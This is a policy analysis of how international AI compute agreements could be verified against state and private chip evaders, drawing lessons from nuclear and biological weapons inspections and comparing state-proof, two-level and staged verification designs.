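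On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The public hasn't seen the evidence, and the Justice Department had still not reached a conclusion in November. The two positions are compatible, because prosecutors need evidence they can use in court, but an outsider can't tell whether the accusation is true.

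The usual solution is to use secret intelligence to find evidence that isn't secret. A service can tell inspectors or police which building to visit without saying why, and they can then count the accelerators themselves. This works against a firm if the host state is willing to search, but when the suspected evader is a state, that state must consent. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to rely ultimately on its own analysis, so each would have to convince only itself before it acted, although its allies would still want to see some evidence.

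### False accusations

Informants can be mistaken, or lie for money, revenge or asylum, as some defectors from weapons programs did. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to hold a grudge, even though their reports had some effect.

An office that receives tips also has to pick out the few useful ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, since an award can come years after a tip and many honest reports lead to no penalty. Still, the figures give some idea of the work involved, which Beri and Baker say a team of only 30 to 50 people handled.

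False tips can outnumber true ones even if few innocent firms are accused. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 firms are hiding chips. If the verifier receives a credible tip about 60% of the guilty firms and 2% of the innocent ones, 60 tips are true and 198 are false, so fewer than a quarter of the accused firms are guilty. A credible tip is therefore ample reason to inspect a firm but not to punish it. Beri and Baker add that punishing firms on false tips would weaken compliance, because a firm that expects a fine either way has less reason to obey.

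Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that someone else can confirm. When findings are ambiguous, they suggest first requesting clarification and then investigating the site or people more closely. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the suspected party switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. As an illustration, switching off 30,000 declared H100s for 30 days would cost about $43 million at $2 an hour for each chip, a price they use in another calculation. A government might accept that once, but it would be less willing to if its rivals could cause a pause whenever they produced an anonymous informant.

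## What do weapons inspections show about state and private evaders?

Inspectors at declared sites have rarely discovered a secret state weapons program. In the best-documented cases, intelligence services or defectors exposed the program, usually after it had run for years. There are fewer famous private cases, and they vary more. Intelligence services broke up A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network, but Japanese police raided the religious group Aum Shinrikyo only after it had killed people with nerve gas.

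The dates in the table are approximate, because a program's starting date depends on what one counts as part of it.

| Evader | What it hid | How long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | 1982 to 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspectors with help from intelligence and a defector |
| Iran, at Natanz | An enrichment plant | Until 2002, after centrifuge work that began in the 1980s | Intelligence or an exiled opposition group |
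| Iran, at Fordow | A second enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 to 2009 | Western intelligence |
| Syria, at Al Kibar | A nuclear reactor | 2001 to 2007 | Intelligence, made public after Israel bombed the site |
| Soviet Union, through Biopreparat | Biological weapons work | 1974 to 1989 | Defectors |
| Khan network | Sales of centrifuge technology | Late 1980s to 2003 | Intelligence and a seized shipment |
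| Iraq's foreign suppliers | Sales of centrifuge parts and machinery | 1980s to 1991 | Equipment and records found in Iraq after the war |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Production of the nerve agent sarin | 1993 to 1995 | Police, after two deadly attacks |

### Iraq

Iraq had signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the safeguards agreement that comes with it. Under such an agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that these checks missed experiments Iraq began in 1982 at Tuwaitha, a research site the IAEA was already inspecting. The experiments were in electromagnetic enrichment, a way of concentrating the kind of uranium that bombs need.

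*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that inspectors in Iraq could normally visit only agreed points in declared facilities, so they didn't see the secret work in neighboring buildings. The inspectors also focused on whether Iraq's declaration was correct and paid little attention to whether it was complete.

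Davis and Kay put the program's cost at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, far more people than any project in the leak model. Yet before 1991 the press had only speculated about it, and the IAEA recalls having no hard information. Some national governments knew a little more. In the year before the war, they were tracking and blocking Iraq's secret purchases for centrifuges, the spinning machines that also enrich uranium. They didn't tell the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this may be because the purchases didn't point to any site the agency could inspect. The IAEA might not have listened anyway, since its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

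Outsiders had also noticed the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, but didn't know what it was for. The site had a 175 MW substation, nearly four times the 45 MW that the illustrative 30,000 accelerators would draw before cooling. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A US plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment from it, which revealed its importance. Experts had overlooked electromagnetic enrichment because they thought it unpromising, and Iraq could buy the materials for it without breaking export controls. A verifier that looks only for the newest accelerators could similarly miss a state that uses many weaker ones.

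After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. On April 18, 1991, Iraq said it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later it declared some nuclear materials and facilities, but not its enrichment program. In June, guards turned inspectors away from a military site at Abu Ghraib, and when the team got in three days later, the site was empty. Davis and Kay say that Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection attempt up to then and had frustrated them all.

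On June 28 the team arrived unannounced at another military site, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry but let some of the inspectors climb a water tower, and from there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the site and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. On July 7 Iraq admitted to a large enrichment program, and 11 days later the IAEA's board formally found it in breach of its agreement.

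Much of the rest came from people and documents. An electrical engineer who had fled Iraq in May described a huge electromagnetic project, which helped inspectors understand what they were seeing. In September, a team of 45 found bomb design reports and purchasing records in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, but the team eventually got about 70,000 pages out.

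By August 1995, four years of inspections, with stronger legal powers than any AI treaty is likely to grant, had not uncovered everything Iraq was hiding. That month, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left the country. Iraq then released much more information about its centrifuges and bomb design, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1995 IAEA document attributes the withholding of information to Kamel's instructions.

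How close Iraq came to a bomb is less clear. Davis and Kay write that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material. But only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main hall were running when the war began. The plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Davis and Kay admit they don't know whether the full plant would have worked.

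### Did accounting fail in the other state cases?

Iraq was an extreme case, but not the only one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the RAND working paper's lead author, reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under safeguards agreements, and that ordinary safeguards weren't enough to reveal them. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. It did so in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special postwar powers.

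An exiled opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing Natanz in 2002, although Baker finds it convincing that US intelligence had told the IAEA first. Iran itself declared the Fordow plant in 2009, shortly before Western governments announced its existence. Iran reportedly declared it only because it had learned that their intelligence services knew about the plant.

Western agencies told the IAEA about a building at Al Kibar in Syria only after Israel bombed it in 2007, too late for inspectors to see it intact. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Records were still useful for testing Syria's explanations. Syria said that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

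North Korea is an exception, because accounting worked as intended there. Soon after the country accepted safeguards, the IAEA's first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted, and US tips about undeclared sites added to the suspicion. But the diplomacy that followed failed, and North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

Accounting probably also deterred states from diverting material, though these cases don't show it. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility. If diversion was too risky, a state that wanted a bomb had to build its own secret plants, which took longer and cost more. Iraq seems to have accepted the need for secret plants until it was in a hurry. After invading Kuwait, it planned to seize uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but gave up the plan when bombing destroyed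 other equipment it needed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 didn't provide for inspections, so the Soviet Union had no inspectors to deceive. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization that made drugs and vaccines. In 1979, a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk caused an anthrax outbreak that made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Much firmer evidence came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organization's former deputy head, gave more details after moving to the United States in 1992.

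Biopreparat may be a better guide to secret AI projects than the nuclear cases. Its laboratories looked much like ordinary pharmaceutical ones, just as a data center training a forbidden model looks like one doing permitted work. Outsiders could see the buildings but needed an insider to tell them what the buildings were for.

### Who caught the private evaders?

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran his country's uranium enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s, he and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British intelligence services had been watching the network for several years by October 2003, when Western authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. Libya soon gave up its weapons program, which exposed more of the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and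 Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Export records didn't stop these sales for well over a decade, though the network is hard to call purely private. Khan headed a state laboratory and had access to state secrets. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval, which many outside observers doubt. Either way, Pakistan had the best chance of searching his offices, and he had made it a nuclear power. A verifier could face the same problem with a chip smuggler whose government finds him useful.

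Iraq's suppliers fit the definition of a private evader better. Davis and Kay report that Iraq easily obtained controlled materials and machinery from a wide variety of Western suppliers. Companies in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Japan, among other countries, had made products used in the program. UN inspectors thought some of these companies might not have known who the final customer was, but that the middlemen certainly did. Customs officers in several countries could have stopped parts of this trade, but inspectors discovered much of it only after the war, when they examined the machines and the seized records.

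Aum Shinrikyo had no government backing, and Japanese police could have searched it at any time with a warrant. In June 1994, it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The initial death toll was seven. Later that year, police found chemical traces of sarin near one of the group's compounds, but they had not raided it when members attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least a dozen more people. The raids began two days later. The police had legal powers that a foreign verifier lacks, and some physical evidence, but they were slow to act against a registered religious organization.

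Two famous cases and a group of suppliers are too few to show how private evaders usually get caught. The sample is also biased, because historians seldom write about plots that a bank clerk or customs officer stopped early. Wasil and colleagues mention a less famous case from the early 2010s, in which a bank's report of suspicious transactions led investigators to an international bribery scheme. The investigators made several arrests and seized more than $100 million. The chip-smuggling prosecutions also depend heavily on company records and searches. On this evidence, records and police can expose private evaders, but not reliably before the harm is done.

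### How the Additional Protocol widened access

The original safeguards agreements had a large gap because of assumptions their negotiators made in the early 1970s. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators thought that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear industry in secret, that intelligence agencies would detect and report any secret plant, and that governments wouldn't accept inspectors with far-reaching rights. Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence agencies.

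The IAEA made some changes under its existing powers. Until 1992, a state normally didn't have to describe a new nuclear facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could build almost the whole plant in secret without breaking the rules. The IAEA then began asking for design information as soon as a state decided to build. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. Each state has to adopt the protocol separately.

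| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state reports** | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel, and factories for certain equipment |
| **Access at a declared site** | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on the site, sometimes at two hours' notice |
| **Access elsewhere** | Special inspections, which the IAEA rarely requests | Any location the IAEA specifies, at 24 hours' notice and with some exceptions |
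| **Trade** | Transfers of nuclear material | Also exports of specially designed nuclear equipment |

The notice periods come from the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. They seem to give an evader ample time, since Iraq had frustrated inspections with as little as six hours' notice. But inspectors can also take environmental samples, because enrichment scatters tiny uranium particles that may remain after the equipment is removed. IAEA inspectors later found processed uranium this way at three undeclared sites in Iran, at least some of which they knew about from other countries' tips.

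The Protocol also has gaps. At an undeclared location, inspectors must start with environmental sampling and can use other methods only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state can also say that it is unable to provide access and offer an alternative, such as a visit to a neighboring site. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA once proposed reporting and verifying both imports and exports, but the final text requires reports only of exports, without systematic checks. It also leaves out goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, which Iraq had relied on for its electromagnetic plant.

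By June 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. According to a 2026 statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the IAEA has cleared 75 states of undeclared nuclear activities and is still evaluating 63. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while applying the Protocol. But he considers the Protocol nearly untested in this respect, because almost no state that applied it is known to have pursued a bomb.

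Iran's case shows how much inspections depend on the state's consent. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, and IAEA inspectors left the country after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. As of early June 2026, the only site they had recently visited was the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). They didn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared, or what had happened to about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained more than ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon.

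### How far does the analogy go?

Baker thinks the main problems of verifying rules on large AI training runs could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. This would require secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the owner's secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand easily. The history of the Protocol supports this advice, since governments took six years to agree on the text even after Iraq showed what was wrong.

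Historians can count only the exposed cases, as with the leaks that Grimes studied, so the historical record may make verification look better than it was. Suppose 20 states ran secret programs, of which intelligence services exposed six and inspectors one. Historians would know of seven cases and find that intelligence had exposed 86% of them, although it had missed 14 of the 20. Baker doubts that many nuclear programs remain hidden, partly because a state with a bomb usually wants its enemies to know. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a government that had secretly trained a model to break into its rivals' computers would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

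A second difference is that nuclear programs leave uranium particles and often lead to tests that are hard to conceal. An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent to uranium particles for AI. An empty hall might still have the cooling plant and power supply of a data center, but inspectors couldn't tell from these which chips had been there or what the chips had computed. Short notice would therefore matter more for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. Iraq emptied the site at Abu Ghraib within three days, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state five days just to explain itself.

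Finding a hidden data center also proves less than finding a hidden nuclear facility. States rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so an undeclared enrichment plant is strong evidence of a weapons program. But an undeclared data center could be running weather forecasts or a bank's software, and its owner may just have failed to register it. Harack and colleagues argue that one state can't reliably learn from outside what another is computing. It can roughly estimate the other's investment in chips and power, but it needs the other's cooperation to learn more.

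Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable target. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 25 kg of bomb-usable uranium or 8 kg of plutonium, though critics say a weapon could need only an eighth to half as much. For AI, the amount of compute needed shrinks as algorithms improve, so a threshold that covers the illustrative 30,000 accelerators today could soon be far too high.

Advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium and the equipment to process it, as Baker points out, so chip purchases are easier to watch than nuclear purchases. This helps the verifier against evaders that import their chips.

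AI projects can also move faster than nuclear programs. The nuclear programs that safeguards missed all ended or were revealed before they produced a weapon, partly because making fissile material takes a long time. Iraq didn't have enough after nine years. A state might need only two to three years to build a data center for the illustrative 30,000 accelerators and train its model. Fordow stayed secret for roughly that long, so an intelligence service that took as long to find the data center might find it only after training finished.

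## Should one verification system be built for both kinds of evader?

A single system could use the same registry, inspectors and research against both kinds of evader, but it would be a mistake to hold every part of it to the standard that states require. That would delay measures that can already work against firms, and some protections that deter governments do little against smugglers. There are three main designs:

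- The state-proof design builds every layer to withstand a government, on the view that weaker evaders will then fail too.
- The two-level design has an international verifier check states, while each state polices its own firms.
- The staged design starts with records and simple chip checks against private evaders, and adds protection against states later.

### Building every layer to withstand states

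Harack and colleagues deliberately make difficult assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss, that better algorithms quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses of AI. They expect methods that work under these conditions to work under easier ones too.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, goes further. It assumes that each government colludes with all of its country's companies, and that the verifier wants to steal the other side's secrets. The system would work in four steps:

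1. Network taps in a data center read the traffic and compute hashes, short codes that would almost certainly differ if the data were different.
2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data to secure computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers check the work against the rules and release only the kind of answer that both sides agreed to in advance.

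If the owner altered the data after the second step, the hashes would no longer match. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because devices from separate supply chains repeat the calculations and compare results. Guards, cameras and random inspections protect the equipment.

The best argument for the state-proof design is that a verifier often can't tell whether an evader is a state or a private actor, as the suspicions about Megaspeed's former chief executive illustrate. Smugglers may also acquire attack methods that a government develops.

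However, the design treats a state as a stronger version of a firm, which isn't quite right. Ansari's standard for states requires only that an attack on a chip leave traces. A chip that meets it could fail against a smuggler whose chips no inspector will ever see. The low-trust draft has the same weakness, because it relies on evaders having a lot to lose from exposure. Its taps also can't reveal an undeclared site.

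The draft's target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted cost as much as an H100, about $31,000 each, equipping them would cost $6.3 billion at 1% and $63 billion at 10%. By comparison, the highest estimate for worldwide location checks was $12.5 million a year. Nobody has shown that the system could meet either percentage.

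Estimates of how soon verification could be ready range from weeks to five years. Harack and colleagues say that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for ideal chip security against a state that cheats in secret, with weaker versions available in months. The system in the low-trust draft is meant to be installable within weeks or months using existing components. That timeline seems optimistic, since analyzing the traffic from network taps is still unsolved.

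### Letting each state police its own firms

The IAEA already leaves much of its bookkeeping to national authorities. Its model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, requires each state to run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. Plant operators measure their material and record every change, and a national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA. The agency then audits the records and takes its own measurements. It can inspect less where the national system is effective and independent of the plant operators.

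Between visits, seals and cameras help the IAEA notice if someone moves material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can begin a special inspection if its information is still inadequate. Brazil and Argentina add another check through their joint agency, which has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants since the early 1990s.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 applies the same division of labor to private evaders. The Council adopted it in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of the Khan network, and it binds every member state. Each state must outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, keep account of related materials, and maintain border and export controls. A Council committee collects national reports and helps states that ask for assistance, but it doesn't investigate or prosecute violations,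 and the resolution provides no inspectors to check whether states comply.

An AI agreement could combine the two precedents. Firms would register their accelerators with a national regulator, which would inspect them, and an international verifier would repeat a random sample of those inspections. Suppose 5% of the regulator's favorable reports were false. Repeating 60 inspections would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, if the verifier could recognize it. But the sample would cover only the sites on the regulator's list.

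The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is close to this design. Each country would gather its own accelerators into monitored data centers, and the others would check that it had done so. Scher and colleagues expect this to be straightforward for large data centers, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller ones, the treaty's technical body would coordinate oversight of what each country does at home.

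The two-level design makes good use of the host state's police, and most firms would deal only with their own government. That should make an agreement easier to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

The design is vulnerable at the national level. Regulators may become too friendly with the companies they oversee, a risk that *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises for AI institutions generally. A government that is evading the rules can also tell its regulator what to report. The international checks would therefore have to withstand states even if the national ones didn't. That should cost less than hardening the national checks too, but the research would take just as long.

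It is also unclear who would run the international level. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive, multilateral decisions on AI. That preference needn't rule out the design, because the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces without an international agency.

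### Starting with private evaders

Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules that use information cloud companies already collect, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Agreements between pairs of countries would come next, with export controls and location tracking, and then a treaty with inspections and more demanding chip functions. Countries could coordinate their domestic rules without a treaty, as they do on money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards and review each other's compliance.

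Chip functions could develop in stages too. The H100 already has counters that track how much computing it does. They were meant for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. But he would use them in the near term where cloud companies cooperate, and develop sealed enclosures for situations that need more assurance.

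The staged design's main advantage is that governments can start now, against the smugglers and front companies they already know about. Ansari warns that laws requiring technology that doesn't exist are unenforceable and damage the regulator's credibility. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the later stages might not be needed, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead in AI, since the US could then govern the most advanced development through domestic law. This arrangement would not address a smaller project, such as one using the illustrative 30,000 H100-equivalents, which China can already supply from its own factories.

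But governments could easily postpone the later stages for too long. Ansari estimates that chip production will stay concentrated enough to support hardware rules until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If governments spent three years on records and customer checks before developing on-chip mechanisms, the mechanisms would become widely used between mid-2035 and the end of 2037, rather than between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari describes the stages as sequential in one place but elsewhere recommends building the national and international parts in parallel. Working in parallel is much safer, at least for the research, which costs far less than equipping every data center.

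| | State-proof | Two-level | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Highest, because every site needs strong protection | Regulators in every country, plus strong protection for the international checks | Low at first, then close to one of the other designs |
| **Intrusion** | Foreign devices and inspectors in every large data center | Mostly a firm's own government, with some foreign inspections | Customer and sales records at first |
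| **Readiness** | About five years for rules on data centers | National rules soon, international checks in about five years | First stage now |
| **Likely failure** | Arrives late and misses smuggled chips | A government protects a firm or cheats itself | The later stages come too late or never |

### Where the published proposals fit

Researchers have published more about tools than about who should use them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals for international agreements, but left out proposals that discuss institutional design.

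Wasil and colleagues come closest to addressing who does what, because they group ten verification methods by the access each one needs. They assume the suspected party is a nation. The last two columns of the table show what changes if it is a firm.

| Group | Methods | If a firm is hiding chips | If a state is hiding chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National technical means**, which need little or no access | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | The host state can add its own records | The verifier has only what it can collect from outside |
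| **Access-dependent methods** | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The host state can order them | The state has to consent |
| **Hardware-dependent methods** | Location tracking, automatic reports from chips | Manufacturers can build them into the chips the firm buys | A chip-making state can leave them out |

Against a firm in a cooperative country, the second group of methods is therefore almost as easy to use as the first. The five methods in the first group need no treaty, so they suit the early part of a staged design. For customs data, Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Governments could check chip exports the same way.

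Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is mainly about state evaders. But it doesn't depend entirely on technology that is secure against states, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing devices. One of its more practical ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could use this limit against firms or states, but only at sites they can monitor.

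Harack and colleagues' report belongs with the state-proof design, though parts of it could start sooner. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years. The report also lists gradual implementation among its best practices, so they might accept a staged start. The low-trust draft is the purest example of the state-proof design, since it requires trust in neither the firms nor the governments.

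The proposal by Baker and colleagues would fit any of the designs, because it allows the inspected party to be a company or a government and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. Most of the proposal is about making each layer hold up against states.

### Would controlling AI chips mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole project is misconceived. He argues in *It's just distributed computing* (2025) that AI is a general function of distributed computing with no clear boundary of its own. To govern it, states would have to control data, computing power, networks and software together, which he calls "total control of distributed computing." He would regulate particular applications instead. In an earlier draft, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he warned that broad restrictions would harm free expression,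 competition and innovation.

One reply is that verification can leave most computing alone. Baker and colleagues leave out small projects and consumer hardware, partly to limit government overreach. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms.

Mueller's objection is stronger if developers can train dangerous models on many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that the most effective responses are chip tracking, whistleblower programs, limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. None of these requires control over all networks or software.

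But *The Closing Window* (2026) concedes that if limits on memory weren't enough, governments might have to lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent evader might disguise them. This monitoring would be a step toward the control Mueller describes. A much lower size limit would also give inspectors thousands more data centers to check.

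Mueller therefore seems wrong about the largest projects today, but he could turn out to be right about smaller ones. His objection applies more strongly to the state-proof design than to the staged design, because the state-proof design extends verification to small data centers from the start.

*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from Mueller's Internet Governance Project, raises a different problem that better technology can't solve. It argues that governments would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their advanced hardware, and couldn't enforce a pause against a powerful state even if they detected a violation. When the group earlier tried to create a neutral organization for attributing cyberattacks, it found that knowing what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit. This is a reason to start with domestic rules, which don't need a rival's consent.

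### When the host state protects the evader

The two-level design assumes that host states want to catch private evaders, but some may ignore, shelter or even hire them. One such host can undermine the rest of the system because a firm can choose where to operate. Suppose a firm would face a 65% risk of detection in nine countries that police it well and 30% in a tenth that doesn't. The average risk is about 62%, but a firm that can move will go to the tenth country and face 30%.

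China's market in smuggled chips shows how hard it can be to say what a host has done wrong. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China. The controls are American law, which China never agreed to enforce, so a dealer in Shenzhen can sell chips exported illegally from the United States without breaking a local ban on the sale. In 2024, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores in China claiming to sell restricted chips.

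The open trade shows that China tolerated these sales, but not that the government organized them. China can restrict chips when it wants to, as it did with imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed exports of the chip again in July 2025. Stopping legal imports is easier than policing scores of dealers, but the H20 restrictions suggest that the lack of a ban on resale is partly a choice.

Under a two-level agreement, China and the United States would both have to require dealers to register chips and report sales. Washington might also be tempted to overlook a hidden cluster at an American company. A ban on unregistered sales would give the police grounds to search a dealer, but it might also drive the trade underground. Journalists would then find fewer vendors, making estimates based on vendor counts less reliable.

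### Who is responsible?

The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules on state responsibility in international law in 2001. A state is responsible for its own agencies, for people acting under its instructions, direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. Otherwise, a firm's violation is not automatically the state's, but the state may have broken a separate duty to prevent it.

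A government that ordered a broker to smuggle accelerators would be responsible for the smuggling. Paying or equipping the broker might not be enough. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that American funding and training of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. The United States would have needed effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. A verifier could rarely prove that a government had such control over a smuggling ring's operations.

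A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by giving each host its own duties to register chips, inspect sites and report violations. The verifier would then only have to show that the host had neglected a duty, no matter who ordered the smuggling.

Baker and colleagues suggest using such reporting duties to work out who is to blame. A cloud company should usually notice a violation on its own chips, and a host government one on its own territory, before an international verifier does. If either reports the violation, the party it reported could be to blame. If it fails to report, it could be complicit. How strongly a failure to report suggests complicity depends on how likely an innocent company or government would be to notice the violation.

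Suppose the verifier finds a hidden cluster that the host didn't report. Before considering this silence, the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is complicit. A complicit host would stay silent 95% of the time. If an innocent host would fail to notice such a cluster only 5% of the time, the chance of complicity rises to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

If an innocent host would miss half of such clusters, the chance is only about 17%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a country's silence is much stronger evidence against it when it has a capable inspectorate. If the evader has split its work among forty cloud companies, perhaps none of them saw enough to report.

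The inference also fails if the host had no duty to report, as when Chinese police ignore a resale that is legal in China. Nor does a report prove that the host is innocent. A complicit government could report a minor broker to protect a more useful one, or report only once it knew that exposure was coming, as Iran reportedly did with Fordow.

Even the original finding may be wrong. The low-trust draft points out that a mismatched hash could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, so that an evader can't blame every one on a malfunction and the verifier doesn't assume they are all violations.

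The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem of proof in 1949. Mines had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters, and nobody had established who laid them. The court refused to conclude from Albania's control of the waters alone that it must have known about the mines. But that control also made direct evidence hard for Britain to obtain, so the court accepted circumstantial evidence. It found that Albania had been watching the strait closely and would have seen anyone laying mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

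A verifier can create similar evidence by giving the host a specific warning, after which the host can't easily claim that it didn't know. In the example with the weak inspectorate, the chance of complicity was 17%. Suppose the verifier tells the host about another site and asks it to search the building. Assume, again for illustration, that an innocent host would ignore this request 5% of the time and a complicit one 80% of the time. If the host ignores it, the chance of complicity rises to about 77%.

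But a complicit host can pass the warning on to the evader. Iraq cleared a site within three days, and a data center's owner could remove at least some of the chips in that time. The verifier would do better to ask for a joint search the same day and watch the building by satellite until the search begins.

The response should depend on why the host failed. A government that lacks inspectors needs training and money, which the Resolution 1540 committee already helps states find for weapons controls. If a capable government keeps refusing to search, suppliers can stop sending it chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. That would put pressure on a country that imports its accelerators, but much less on one that makes them.
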